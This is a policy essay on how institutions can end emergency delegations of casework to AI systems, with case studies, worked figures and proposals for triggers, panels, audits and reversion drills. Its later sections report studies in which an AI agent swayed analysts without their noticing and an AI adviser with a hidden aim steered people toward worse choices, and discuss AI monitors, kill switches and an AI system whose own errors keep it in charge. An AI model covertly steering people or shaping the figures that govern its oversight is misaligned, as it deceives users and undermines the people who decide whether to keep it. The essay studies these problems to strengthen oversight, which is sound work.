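Trump replaced some of the lost tariffs within a day, using Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a surcharge on imports of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days when the country has a serious balance-of-payments deficit. The emergency power he had used before had no such cap or time limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), his proclamation under Section 122 cited large and persistent trade deficits, as his emergency declaration had. The government's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that Section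 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits.

In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted the government's position that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency. If the government is right, almost no one but the president can declare such an emergency over, since Congress can rarely get the votes to override a veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that unless courts insist on clear wording, powers that Congress delegates "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve."

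#### How much to expect of judges

Samer Saffarini argued in the Virginia Law Review Online in 2025 that strict judicial review would deter financial regulators from declaring false emergencies, because an agency that could not prove its emergency would lose in public. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replies that courts review decisions after the fact and with little current information. In a bank panic, money can vanish within hours, long before a judge could rule. Fear of losing a lawsuit might make regulators hesitate when they should act. Menon would have Congress define the factual triggers, scope and duration of emergency powers in advance.

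The Canadian and American cases support Menon on speed, but his objection applies mainly to the start of a crisis. By the end, the facts are easier to establish, and a ruling that takes a few months does less damage than one that blocks a rescue overnight. Judges could help the benefits agency at that stage if the rule behind the delegation gave claimants a right to sue and specified which figures the court should examine.

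### Expert committees

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) formally decides when an international health emergency begins and ends, with advice from a committee of outside specialists. The Covid-19 committee met in January 2023, three years into the emergency. WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) records that the director-general accepted the committee's advice to continue the emergency.

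At its next meeting, in May, the committee advised him to end the emergency. The members pointed to falling deaths, fewer admissions to hospitals and intensive care units, and high immunity in the population, according to the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). He agreed, and WHO announced that he would convene another committee to advise on managing Covid-19 in the long term.

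The members understood the evidence better than most judges or legislators would, and they held none of the powers that governments had taken. But their finding did not oblige any government to give up those powers. The US public health emergency ended six days later under American law, on a date the federal government had announced months before.

WHO's polio emergency, by contrast, is now in its thirteenth year. The director-general declared it on May 5, 2014, and asked the committee to reassess it every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. At its 45th meeting, in May 2026, the committee unanimously concluded that the emergency should continue because wild poliovirus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan. WHO did not announce this three-month extension until August 25, as The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global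 Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reported. The committee held its 46th meeting on September 30, according to TravelHealthPro's *Polio*.

The committee has a good reason for each extension. Governments are trying to eradicate polio, and any remaining transmission can carry the virus across a border. But a committee asked whether a risk persists will nearly always find some risk, so an emergency with that test can last as long as the disease. Expertise doesn't solve this, because the problem is the question the experts are asked. If the benefits agency set up a panel of outside experts, it should ask them whether claims have fallen to the level that caseworkers handled before the crisis, not whether claims might surge again, since they always might.

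### Numerical triggers

A formula can end an emergency measure without anyone having to declare the emergency over. The US extended benefits programme gives extra weeks of payments to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, when unemployment in their state is high and has risen. Under a rule that many states adopted, the payments start when the state's average unemployment rate over three months is at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. The payments stop when either condition is no longer met, but the programme has to stay on or off for at least 13 weeks at a time to keep a state from switching back and forth.

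Suppose a state's unemployment rate rises from 5 percent in 2008 to 10 percent in 2009 and stays there. The state qualifies in 2009 and 2010, because 10 percent is twice the 2008 rate. In 2011 the comparison years are 2009 and 2010, when the rate was also 10 percent, so the payments stop although unemployment has not fallen.

Many real states were heading for this result after the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2010 Congress let states temporarily compare their unemployment rate with the previous three years instead of two. The state in the example could then keep the payments through 2011 but would lose them in 2012. California lost its extended benefits in much the same way in May 2012, when unemployment was still close to 11 percent.

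The 2010 change is easy to defend, because the hardship came from high unemployment and the formula had measured only whether unemployment was rising. But the change also shows that a trigger is reliable only if it is hard to change, since people with a stake in a power will find good reasons to adjust the number that would end it. The federal government was temporarily paying the whole cost of most extended benefits, instead of the usual half, so a state that adopted the longer comparison kept receiving federal money.

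An institution can guard against this by requiring the same vote to change the formula as to renew the delegation. It can also set the ending threshold well below the starting one. If the benefits agency may bring in its AI system when claims exceed 10,000 a day but must withdraw it when they average no more than 5,000, a few busy days will not restart the delegation.

### A minister who has to take medical advice

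In April 2020, Australia's government released COVIDSafe, a phone app that recorded which users had been near one another so that health officials could trace infections. Many people worried that the government would keep the data or use it for policing. Parliament responded in May with a law that limited the use of the data and set out how the scheme would end.

The health minister had to name an end date once satisfied that the app was no longer needed to control Covid-19, or no longer likely to be effective. The minister first had to consult the chief medical officer or a national committee of senior health officials, or consider their recommendations. From the end date, the government could not collect any more data and had to delete the central database as soon as reasonably practicable.

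Those automatic consequences are the law's best feature. The finding removed a legal permission and also obliged the people running the system to dismantle it. The second ground for ending is also unusual and useful, because an emergency tool can become pointless while the emergency continues, and a test based only on the disease would keep it running.

The weak point was the timing. The advisers could recommend an end, but the minister did not have to act until satisfied. After a change of government, the new minister, Mark Butler, set the end date as August 16, 2022. By then the app had cost more than A$21 million and had identified only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. A more independent decision-maker would probably have found it ineffective much sooner. The decision was also easy for Butler, because his party had not introduced the app and health officials had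 never relied on it.

### Officials who hold the power themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let companies sell unapproved medical devices in an emergency if there is no adequate approved alternative. First, the secretary of health and human services, who heads the department that includes the FDA, has to declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The secretary also decides when circumstances no longer justify them.

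This declaration is legally separate from the better-known public health emergency. The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026) explains that the device authorisations stayed in force after the public health emergency expired on May 11, 2023. More than three years later, on June 29, 2026, the secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of Covid-19 tests, protective masks and other devices. The authorisations will end on December 26, 2026, after 180 days' notice.

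The delay does not prove abuse, because hospitals were using many of these products and their makers needed time to gather the evidence for ordinary approval. But no outside body had to agree that emergency use should continue, and the end of the public health emergency did not force the secretary to decide whether it should. An institution can make the same mistake with an AI delegation if it announces that "the emergency" is over without saying which permission ends as a result.

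The notice period gives manufacturers time to apply through one of three ordinary routes. In a 510(k) submission, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. If the FDA has accepted an application for review before December 26, it does not intend to object to continued sales while it decides. Acceptance means only that the application is complete enough to review. Some products will therefore stay on sale beyond the end date with neither an emergency authorisation nor ordinary approval.

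#### Two machine-learning devices

CLEWICU, made by CLEW Medical, uses machine learning to predict which intensive care patients are likely to deteriorate. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on May 26, 2020, to predict respiratory failure and unstable blood circulation. In early 2021 the company obtained ordinary 510(k) clearance for a version that predicts unstable circulation, but the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) still listed the emergency authorisation more than two years later. Ending the emergency authorisation will not affect uses that the ordinary clearance covers.

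This is a reasonable way for an emergency system to become permanent, because the maker had to submit the product to the review that the emergency had let it skip. But the emergency and ordinary permissions did not have to match. When an institution moves an AI system from emergency to ordinary authority, it should check each function separately. Otherwise, a function that never passed the ordinary review may stay in use with the rest.

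The FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor for emergency use on March 19, 2021. The monitor is an armband with light sensors that measure the pulse for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model then checks for signs of abnormal blood clotting, which is common in Covid-19 patients, and coloured lights show the result. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* described it as a screening aid for people without symptoms who had already passed a temperature check, and said nobody should use it to diagnose or rule out infection.

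Tiger Tech's authorisation was also still on the November 2023 list. The monitor loses its legal basis on December 26 unless the company has obtained ordinary approval for this use or the FDA accepts an application from it before then. Neither device replaced a clinician's decision, so hospitals that stop using them do not face a gap like the benefits agency's.

### Choosing a decider

The table rates each decider on the cases above.

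| Decider | Independence | Speed | Information | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts (Chastleton, Canada) | High | 20 months or more | Mostly what the parties supply | Strong, but limited to the question before the court |
| Expert committee (WHO) | High, though only advisory | Reviews about every three months | Strong | None over governments |
| Numerical trigger (extended benefits) | High until someone changes the formula | Weeks | Only what the formula measures | Automatic |
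| Minister taking advice (COVIDSafe) | Low | Over two years | Strong, if the minister listens | Strong, with deletion of the data |
| Holder of the power (medical devices) | None | Over three years after the public health emergency | Strong | Strong |

Those with the most power to end these measures promptly often had the least reason to hurry. The minister and the secretary could both have acted earlier. Only the trigger ended a measure soon after its condition was no longer met, and in California it did so while the problem persisted.

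The benefits agency can combine a trigger with a panel so that each corrects the other's main weakness. Suppose the delegation ends 21 days after new claims have averaged no more than 5,000 a day for four weeks. A panel of three outsiders, whom the agency's managers neither appoint nor pay, can postpone the end by 30 days if it explains in writing why the figure is misleading. The trigger prevents delay, while the panel can respond to circumstances it omits. If the managers ignore the result, a claimant can ask a court to enforce it, which takes less time than having judges decide for themselves whether the emergency is over.

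The threshold should stay at 5,000 even if the agency has lost staff. If the test were instead whether the current caseworkers could cope, ordinary demand would count as an emergency for as long as the agency was short of staff. Managers could then prolong their own emergency powers by not replacing people who resign. With a fixed threshold, the emergency may be declared over before the agency is ready, but the board then has to openly acknowledge a shortage of caseworkers instead of calling it a crisis in claims.

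### When the AI system supplies the figures

Whoever decides that the emergency is over needs figures, and the AI system may be the one producing them. If software receives, sorts and decides every claim, the agency depends on that same software to know how many claims arrive, how urgent they are and how many decisions are wrong. A panel can be independent of the managers and still depend on the system it is judging. Ordinary errors in the figures can mislead the panel even if the system deceives no one.

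In a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, the Tiger Tech monitor flagged 98.6 percent of the 69 who were infected and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of those who were not. Suppose a health office screened 10,000 people a day with an equally accurate detector and counted each flag as a case, which the FDA's instructions for the monitor would not allow.

| People infected | Infected people flagged | Uninfected people flagged | Total flags |
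|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 986 | 495 | 1,481 |
| 100 | 99 | 545 | about 643 |
| 0 | 0 | 550 | 550 |

When infections fall by 90 percent, the count falls by only 57 percent, and it cannot fall below about 550 even if no one is infected. If the office had promised to end the emergency at fewer than 500 cases a day, the emergency would never end. A system that detects fraud, cyberattacks or threats would have the same problem, because its false alarms continue after the real danger has passed.

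An AI system's decisions can also affect the measure used to decide whether the emergency is over. Suppose 4,500 people a day newly apply for benefits, which is less than the normal load. If the system wrongly refuses a fifth of all claims and each of those people applies again, the agency receives 4,500 ÷ 0.8, or 5,625 claims a day. That is above the threshold of 5,000, so the system stays in charge because of its own mistakes. Counting first applications separately would show that new demand is below the threshold.

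The opposite error is to mistake the system's success for the end of the crisis. If the software decides all 40,000 claims on the day they arrive, there is no backlog, and a panel that looked only at the backlog might conclude that caseworkers could take over. The number of people asking for help is a better measure of whether the crisis has ended.

#### Independent counts and their limits

The simplest remedy is to count things before the system processes them. A web server can log how many people submit a first application, and a separate office can keep that log. The panel can also use outside figures, such as employers' reports of job losses. The WHO committee justified ending the Covid-19 emergency with figures on deaths and hospital admissions, which depend less than case counts do on how many people governments test. But outside figures often arrive weeks late and may measure something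 slightly different. Job losses, for example, do not show how many people are eligible for a benefit.

An audit can measure how many claims the system gets wrong, which an outside count cannot. Caseworkers decide some claims again, as they might before a renewal vote, but here the panel picks the files at random and removes the system's decisions first. A sample of 1,000 files would occupy 50 caseworkers for a day. If the system's true error rate is 5 percent, this sample will usually give an estimate between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, which is precise enough for most decisions.

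The audit can also miss problems. If the system summarised a claimant's documents and left out an important letter, a caseworker who reads only the summary will probably make the same mistake. The auditors therefore need the original documents, and they should telephone some of the claimants. People who gave up before applying have no file, so they will not appear in the sample. Caseworkers also make mistakes, and after a long delegation they may make more of them. A disagreement between caseworker and software is therefore a reason to look more closely at the claim, not proof that the software was wrong.

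A second AI system could check every file instead of a sample, at little cost, and would catch many clerical errors. But the two systems may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data or come from the same company, and their agreement would then make a wrong figure look reliable. The second system is most useful for choosing files for people to examine in addition to the random sample.

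Agencies also need a rule for figures that are missing or disputed. If the delegation continues whenever the figures are in doubt, managers have little reason to keep good records. But if it ends automatically, a crisis that disrupts record-keeping could remove the AI system when the agency needs it most. A workable compromise is to let the board extend the delegation once, for 30 days, while outsiders establish the facts. After that, the people who want to keep the system would have to show that the emergency continues.

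### Emergency powers over AI

In 2026, American lawmakers proposed emergency powers that would let officials shut down dangerous AI systems. These powers would take authority away from AI rather than delegate it, but someone would still have to declare the emergency over and decide when a system may run again.

Commentary on the proposals concentrated on the start of an emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) considered it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, written for Scientific American in September, reported on what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Frazier (2026) came closer to the worry about lasting powers in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warning that fear of AI could make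 officials used to invoking emergency powers before any emergency had occurred.

Three commentaries are a small sample, and the bills may cover how shutdowns end in more detail than the debate around them did. If a shutdown power includes no way to end the shutdown, officials might keep a harmless system off for years because nobody wants to be responsible for restarting it. Or a hospital or benefits agency that depends on the system might press for a restart within days, before anyone has established what went wrong. Whoever decides on a restart will need evidence that the fault is gone, and much of it may come from the company that built the system and wants it back in service.

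## Keeping people able to do the work

After an expiry clause or an end declaration removes an AI system's permission, people can resume the work only if the institution has kept the staff, tools and records they need to do it. This parallel human capacity comes in three grades.

- With a live human share, people decide some of the real cases throughout the delegation. They are in practice on the day it ends.
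- A trained reserve consists of people who know the work but currently do something else, such as caseworkers whom the agency has moved to the telephones. They need a refresher before they can resume.
- With written procedures alone, the agency has a manual but nobody practised in using it. It has to find recruits and somebody able to teach them.

A manual costs almost nothing to keep and may satisfy an auditor checking for a fallback plan. But it is the type of fallback most likely to fail, because people who have never decided a claim will have to learn the job while thousands of claimants wait.

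Even practised caseworkers need more than their skills. Their case software has to run with the AI switched off, and their passwords and licences have to be valid. They need readable files that contain the original documents and the reasons for earlier decisions instead of a score. They also need the legal power to sign. If the agency has changed its rules so that only the system can issue a payment order, it has to change them back first. Some company also has to be willing to repair or replace the older tools, and suppliers can leave the market while the equipment still works.

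### What it costs to let caseworkers go

Suppose 3 percent of the benefits agency's caseworkers leave each month and the agency replaces none of them. After two years, about 120 of the 250 remain (250 × 0.97²⁴). They can decide 2,400 of the 5,000 claims that arrive on a normal day. If the delegation ends then and the agency takes 85 working days to train 130 recruits, 2,600 claims a day go undecided during the training and the backlog reaches 221,000.

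Even with the full staff restored, the caseworkers only keep pace with new claims, so each new claimant waits behind that backlog of 44 working days until the agency pays for overtime or extra staff.

The agency can avoid this by replacing people as they leave. It would hire seven or eight a month, or 180 over two years, and about 32 of them would be in training at any time. Compared with letting the workforce shrink, this takes about 150 more person-years of casework and 64 of training. If a person-year costs $60,000, this adds about $13 million. If the surge lasts nearly the whole two years, that is 67 cents for each of 19.2 million claims.

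Each of the 250 caseworkers could spend one day a week deciding new claims and the other days handling appeals and checking the system's refusals. On any given day, 50 of them would decide 1,000 new claims, or 2.5 percent of the total at the height of the crisis. The agency would have to test whether one day a week is enough practice.

Letting the staff shrink still looks cheaper in the agency's accounts. Training 130 recruits at the end takes 11,050 working days and clearing the backlog takes another 11,050, which together cost about $5.5 million. But those accounts leave out the harm to claimants, who wait about two months for money they need for rent.

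The agency could save even more by hiring the 130 recruits 85 working days before the permission expires, for about $2.8 million. That would prevent the backlog if the board had firmly decided by then not to renew the permission. It would not help if the system failed without warning or a court suspended it.

### Backups that survived and backups that closed

Engineers have long kept older systems in reserve behind newer ones, and some of those reserves have lasted much better than others.

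#### Radio beacons

Pilots in the United States used to navigate mainly by VORs, ground radio beacons that show an aircraft its direction from the station. Most now use the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps some of the beacons in case GPS fails, and it chose which ones by first defining what a pilot must still be able to do. According to the FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, aircraft can fly from beacon to beacon at 5,000 feet or more above the ground and will have at least one airport within 100 nautical miles where they can land without GPS. Where two neighbouring airports both qualified, the FAA (2016) generally picked the one that required fewer beacons.

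The FAA planned to reduce the network in the contiguous states from 896 beacons to 590, according to its *VOR MON Program* (2023). By April 2026 it had shut down 215 and was ending the reduction programme early because of limited funds and other priorities, as Lawrence reported in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (2026). Closing beacons also costs money, so the shortage of funds has left more of them in place than planned.

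But many of those beacons are in poor condition, which a simple count would not reveal. Most of the FAA's older ground navigation equipment has been running for over 30 years and is "becoming unsustainable", according to Lawrence. The reduction programme did not pay to renew the remaining beacons, and the FAA has no contract to buy new ones. A 2025 market survey found two companies with viable products. One option under consideration is taking parts from some beacons to repair others.

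The beacons also have everyday users. Pilots without GPS may still navigate by them, though sometimes on longer routes, according to *VOR Minimum Operational Network*, a page from AOPA, the main US association of private pilots. Regular use exposes faults, and it means there are people who would notice and oppose the network's closure.

#### Loran-C

Loran-C was a radio navigation system dating from 1957. A receiver worked out its position from small differences in the arrival times of pulses from several stations. In October 2009 Congress allowed the US Coast Guard to close the system on two conditions. According to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the head of the Coast Guard had to certify that closure would not harm safety at sea, and the secretary of homeland security had to certify that GPS did not need Loran-C as a backup. Both certifications were complete within about ten weeks,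 and the Coast Guard began shutting down the 24 stations in February 2010.

The government's case for closing Loran-C was reasonable but incomplete. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), few people still used the system, its designers had not intended it as a backup for GPS, and ships and aircraft had other navigation aids. But GPS also supplies precise time to telephone networks and power grids, and officials closed Loran-C, a possible fallback, while they were still studying whether those services needed a national backup.

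An independent team had unanimously recommended upgrading Loran as a backup for GPS, and the government had spent $160 million over ten years partly modernising it, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. Officials expected closure to save $190 million over five years. *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a commentary from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called that figure dubious because it left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

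#### Navigation by the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and then had to bring it back. Navigators use this method to find a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. The Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. It resumed teaching ship navigators in 2011 and Academy students in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam GPS or attack its satellites.

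The new Academy course took only about three hours, enough to introduce the method but not to make anyone good at it. Restoring the training was fairly easy because the tools are cheap and the government had kept publishing the almanac that navigators need. The US Merchant Marine Academy had also kept teaching the subject and could help the Navy. A benefits agency that lost its last experienced caseworkers might find no other institution that still knew its rules.

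#### Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also erased computers and disabled devices that linked the control rooms to substations, so operators could not simply reverse the commands. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to keep operating some equipment manually.

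The companies could do this because the breakers had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. A more modern grid without such controls might have taken longer to recover. The case is good evidence for keeping manual equipment and practised crews. It is weaker evidence about people who have not made the decisions for years, because the Ukrainian companies had lost a tool for remote switching, but their staff had been making the decisions until that day.

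#### Why some of them lasted

Regular use is a better explanation than size for which backups survived. The United States still has about 680 of the beacons in its original plan, which some pilots still needed, but it closed 24 Loran-C stations, which had few remaining users. Ukrainian crews needed to work on substations for ordinary repairs, whereas a sextant is of little daily use on a ship with GPS.

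Who pays probably matters too. The FAA is responsible for the aircraft that would be in trouble without beacons, whereas the Coast Guard was paying for a system whose main future beneficiaries might have been telephone and power companies. Four well-known cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that it is better to have people keep doing a share of the live work than to hold them in reserve. Managers can more easily cut a team that is waiting for an emergency than one that decides 1,000 claims a day.

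### When people only confirm the AI's answer

Keeping a share of live cases for humans does little good if caseworkers see the system's answer and approve it. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), which reports a randomised trial testing this assumption.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts had about an hour to study data on a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end its advice programme for farms. Four times, they had to choose between two defensible methods, such as different ways to measure productivity. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour each time.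 The researchers instructed the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. An auditor who read those explanations would have had little reason to suspect the agent's influence.

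Both options were sound, so the 86 percent measures influence rather than error. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's earlier positions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

Cornelißen notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the trial covered one task with artificial data and that the analysts were new to the subject. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. But an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91 percent of test runs, so ordinary systems have preferences too. Benefit rules often give one right answer, which should make a caseworker harder to sway. They also leave some questions to judgement, such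 as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If all 250 caseworkers followed the system on such questions, its preferences would become the agency's policy without anyone having chosen it.

Even experienced staff may make worse judgments when they use automated aids. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled got worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, according to The Transmitter. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some participants an AI adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. About 79 to 87 percent of participants in those scenarios still called the advisers helpful, so an agency cannot rely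 on caseworkers' satisfaction with a system as a check on it.

Cornelißen advises people to write down their own view before they consult an agent. This probably helps, since the agent stated its position first in 77 percent of the trial's decisions. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed, though good arguments may have persuaded some of them. In the share of live cases left to people, it is safer for caseworkers to record a binding decision before they see anything the system has produced, including its summary of the file.

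The agency should also pick these claims at random. If managers gave people only the easy claims, their figures would look good while they lost practice on hard ones.

#### Seeded errors

Some claims will still reach caseworkers with the system's recommendation attached. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are constantly told to double-check AI output but have almost no means of doing so effectively. The agency can at least measure whether the checking works by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many of them caseworkers reject.

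Other fields already test people on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the assessors already know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies, which increasingly let AI agents do and review their research, measure what share of deliberately flawed proposals the responsible people override. The companies have tested their automated monitors in this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

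Suppose the benefits agency adds 200 fictitious claims to its caseload over a month, each with a planted error, and caseworkers catch 160 of the errors. The agency would estimate a detection rate of 80 percent, give or take about 6 points, from only 80 hours of work. The real rate is probably lower because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, people are more careful when they suspect a test. The claims should be fictitious so that no real person loses a payment when a caseworker misses an error.

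Seeded errors can't be used to detect the influence that the Anthropic trial found, because neither option in that trial was wrong. The agency can measure this influence by giving similar claims to two groups of caseworkers and showing only one group the system's answer. If 80 percent of decisions match the system's in the group that doesn't see the answer, and 97 percent match in the group that does, seeing it changed about 17 percent of decisions. A high rate of agreement alone would be weak evidence of influence, since the system may be right.

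### When full capacity is unaffordable

This approach assumes that people could do the work if they stayed in practice. But claims may never fall back to 5,000 a day. If they stayed at 40,000, the agency would need 2,000 caseworkers, costing $120 million a year, eight times its original payroll. Few governments would pay for that when software can do the work.

AI companies already have more AI activity than people can check. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week and that people review about 50 of them. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take almost two years, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

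The AI system may also be more accurate than caseworkers. If it gets 2 percent of claims wrong and they get 5 percent wrong, having caseworkers decide 1,000 live claims a day causes 30 extra mistakes. It is hard to justify those mistakes to the affected claimants by saying that caseworkers need practice. The agency can reduce the harm by comparing each caseworker's recorded decision with the system's before it takes effect, and sending disagreements to a second caseworker. At these error rates, there would be at most 70 disagreements a day, which is work for three or four people. Some mistakes would remain, and a field in which a single error can kill would need to give people a smaller share of live cases or use realistic simulations instead.

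Keeping some caseworkers is still sensible despite both difficulties. The FAA planned its beacon network around what pilots would need in an outage, and the benefits agency could likewise start by identifying the claims that cannot wait. If one claimant in ten would lose a home or go without medicine because of a delay, those 4,000 claims a day would occupy 200 caseworkers. The agency could pay the other claimants a flat provisional amount and have staff correct it later, provided it already had the legal power to make such payments.

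It would also need people to teach recruits. If urgent claims keep 200 caseworkers busy, only caseworkers beyond those 200 can teach. The table shows how fast core teams of different sizes could grow, assuming that each teacher can train four recruits in 85 working days, nobody resigns, and enough people apply.

| Core team | After 85 working days | After 170 | After 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
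| 210 | 250 | 450 | 1,450 |
| 250 | 450 | 1,450 | 2,000 or more |

A team of 200 can keep urgent payments going but can never grow, while a team of 250 can rebuild the agency's full workforce in just over a year. Resignations would raise the minimum team size. If 3 percent of staff resigned each month, a team of 210 would fall below 200 before its first recruits were ready.

The core team would still help an agency that could never afford 2,000 caseworkers. The agency could switch off a faulty system without abandoning the most vulnerable claimants, and it would have people able to judge a replacement. It could also permanently take back one kind of decision, such as refusals. But it could not reclaim all the work, so its board should review the system as ordinary automation.

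## Drills that return the work to people

In a reversion drill, people do the work that an AI system normally does for an hour, a day or longer. The benefits agency might withhold 500 of Tuesday's claims from its system and give them to 25 caseworkers. If the caseworkers' passwords have lapsed, or the files contain only the system's summaries, the agency finds out while the system can still process the claims.

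Other exercises can look much the same in an annual report. In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, managers talk through what they would do. This can expose disagreements about who is in charge, but nobody decides a claim. A functional exercise goes further, because people act in their real roles while organisers simulate the event. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran one in March 2022 in which more than 2,000 people practised responding to a cyberattack, according to its *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2023).

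A reversion drill, in which people take the work back from the AI, tests both their skill and whether the forms, queues and software they use still work. A shutdown test checks only that a system stops when someone orders it to, and ordinary training teaches individuals with prepared examples.

### Design choices

Advance notice gives people a reason to prepare. Johns Hopkins Medicine gave its staff more than four months' notice of a simulated computer outage across six hospitals and other units. They used the time to think through backup plans, print telephone numbers and copy patient records, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*. That preparation may have been more useful than the exercise itself, but a good result after four months' notice is weak evidence that staff could handle an outage without warning.

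*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes how the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots tested the effect of surprise by putting 18 pilots through emergencies in a flight simulator. The pilots responded well and in much the same way when an emergency came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. The benefits agency could announce its first drill, so that people fix the obvious problems, and hold later ones without warning.

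At the height of the crisis, a drill can cover only part of the work, since handing everything back for a day would leave 35,000 claims undecided. But a partial drill can miss faults that appear only at full scale. The old case software may run well for 25 people and crash when 250 log in. The agency also needs a day-long drill that returns all the work to people, held once claims have fallen close to 5,000 and before the delegation ends.

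Longer drills expose different problems. An hour is enough to find out who can log in, and a day shows how fast people work. Claims that depend on a letter from an employer may take a week or more, so testing them may require a drill of that length. According to *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals*, a German university hospital simulated the first 72 hours of a complete computer failure. Before the simulation, the hospital spent eight months examining every process that depended on computers and writing paper procedures where it had none.

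A drill held when there is little to do doesn't test how people would handle a normal workload. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned outage from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff used a backup program to issue 22 prescriptions, each of which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. Night is the right time to upgrade a server, but those figures can't show how the backup would perform at ten in the morning. Simulations can be just as undemanding. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* used seven simulated patients to train staff at a hospital with about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, and assumed that the network would keep working.

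Who scores a drill matters because the people who run it usually want it to go well. Johns Hopkins had 30 evaluators and controllers for 600 participants. The German hospital surveyed participants, who gave the exercise 85 percent for usefulness. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group that holds drills every quarter, celebrated its best participation yet, 396 responses, in its *Clinical Notes from the CNIO* (2024). Opinions and attendance help organisers improve a drill, but they don't show whether patients would have received the right drugs. The benefits agency should have outsiders check the decisions against the original documents.

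The agency should also decide in advance what happens after a failed drill. It might require refresher training and a repeat drill within 30 days, then a report to the board if the repeat fails too. A cancelled drill should count as a failed one. Failure must not automatically extend the AI system's authority, because managers who want to keep the system would then benefit from a bad result.

### What to measure

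Four measures cover most of what the agency needs to know. The pass marks below are examples for a drill at the normal workload.

| Measure | How to count it | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | From the moment the system stops until caseworkers are deciding claims at their normal pace | Half a working day |
| Throughput | Claims completed per caseworker in eight hours, with overtime recorded | 20 |
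| Error rate | Share of decisions that outside assessors find wrong | Under 8% |
| Backlog afterwards | Claims, appeals and calls still waiting because of the drill | None after five working days |

Timing of the takeover has to start when the system fails, because people may take some time to notice the failure. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour outage in a London intensive care unit. The unit's plan for moving to paper kept care going, but staff were slow to work out what had broken because the network had failed only in places and the hospital had no general plan.

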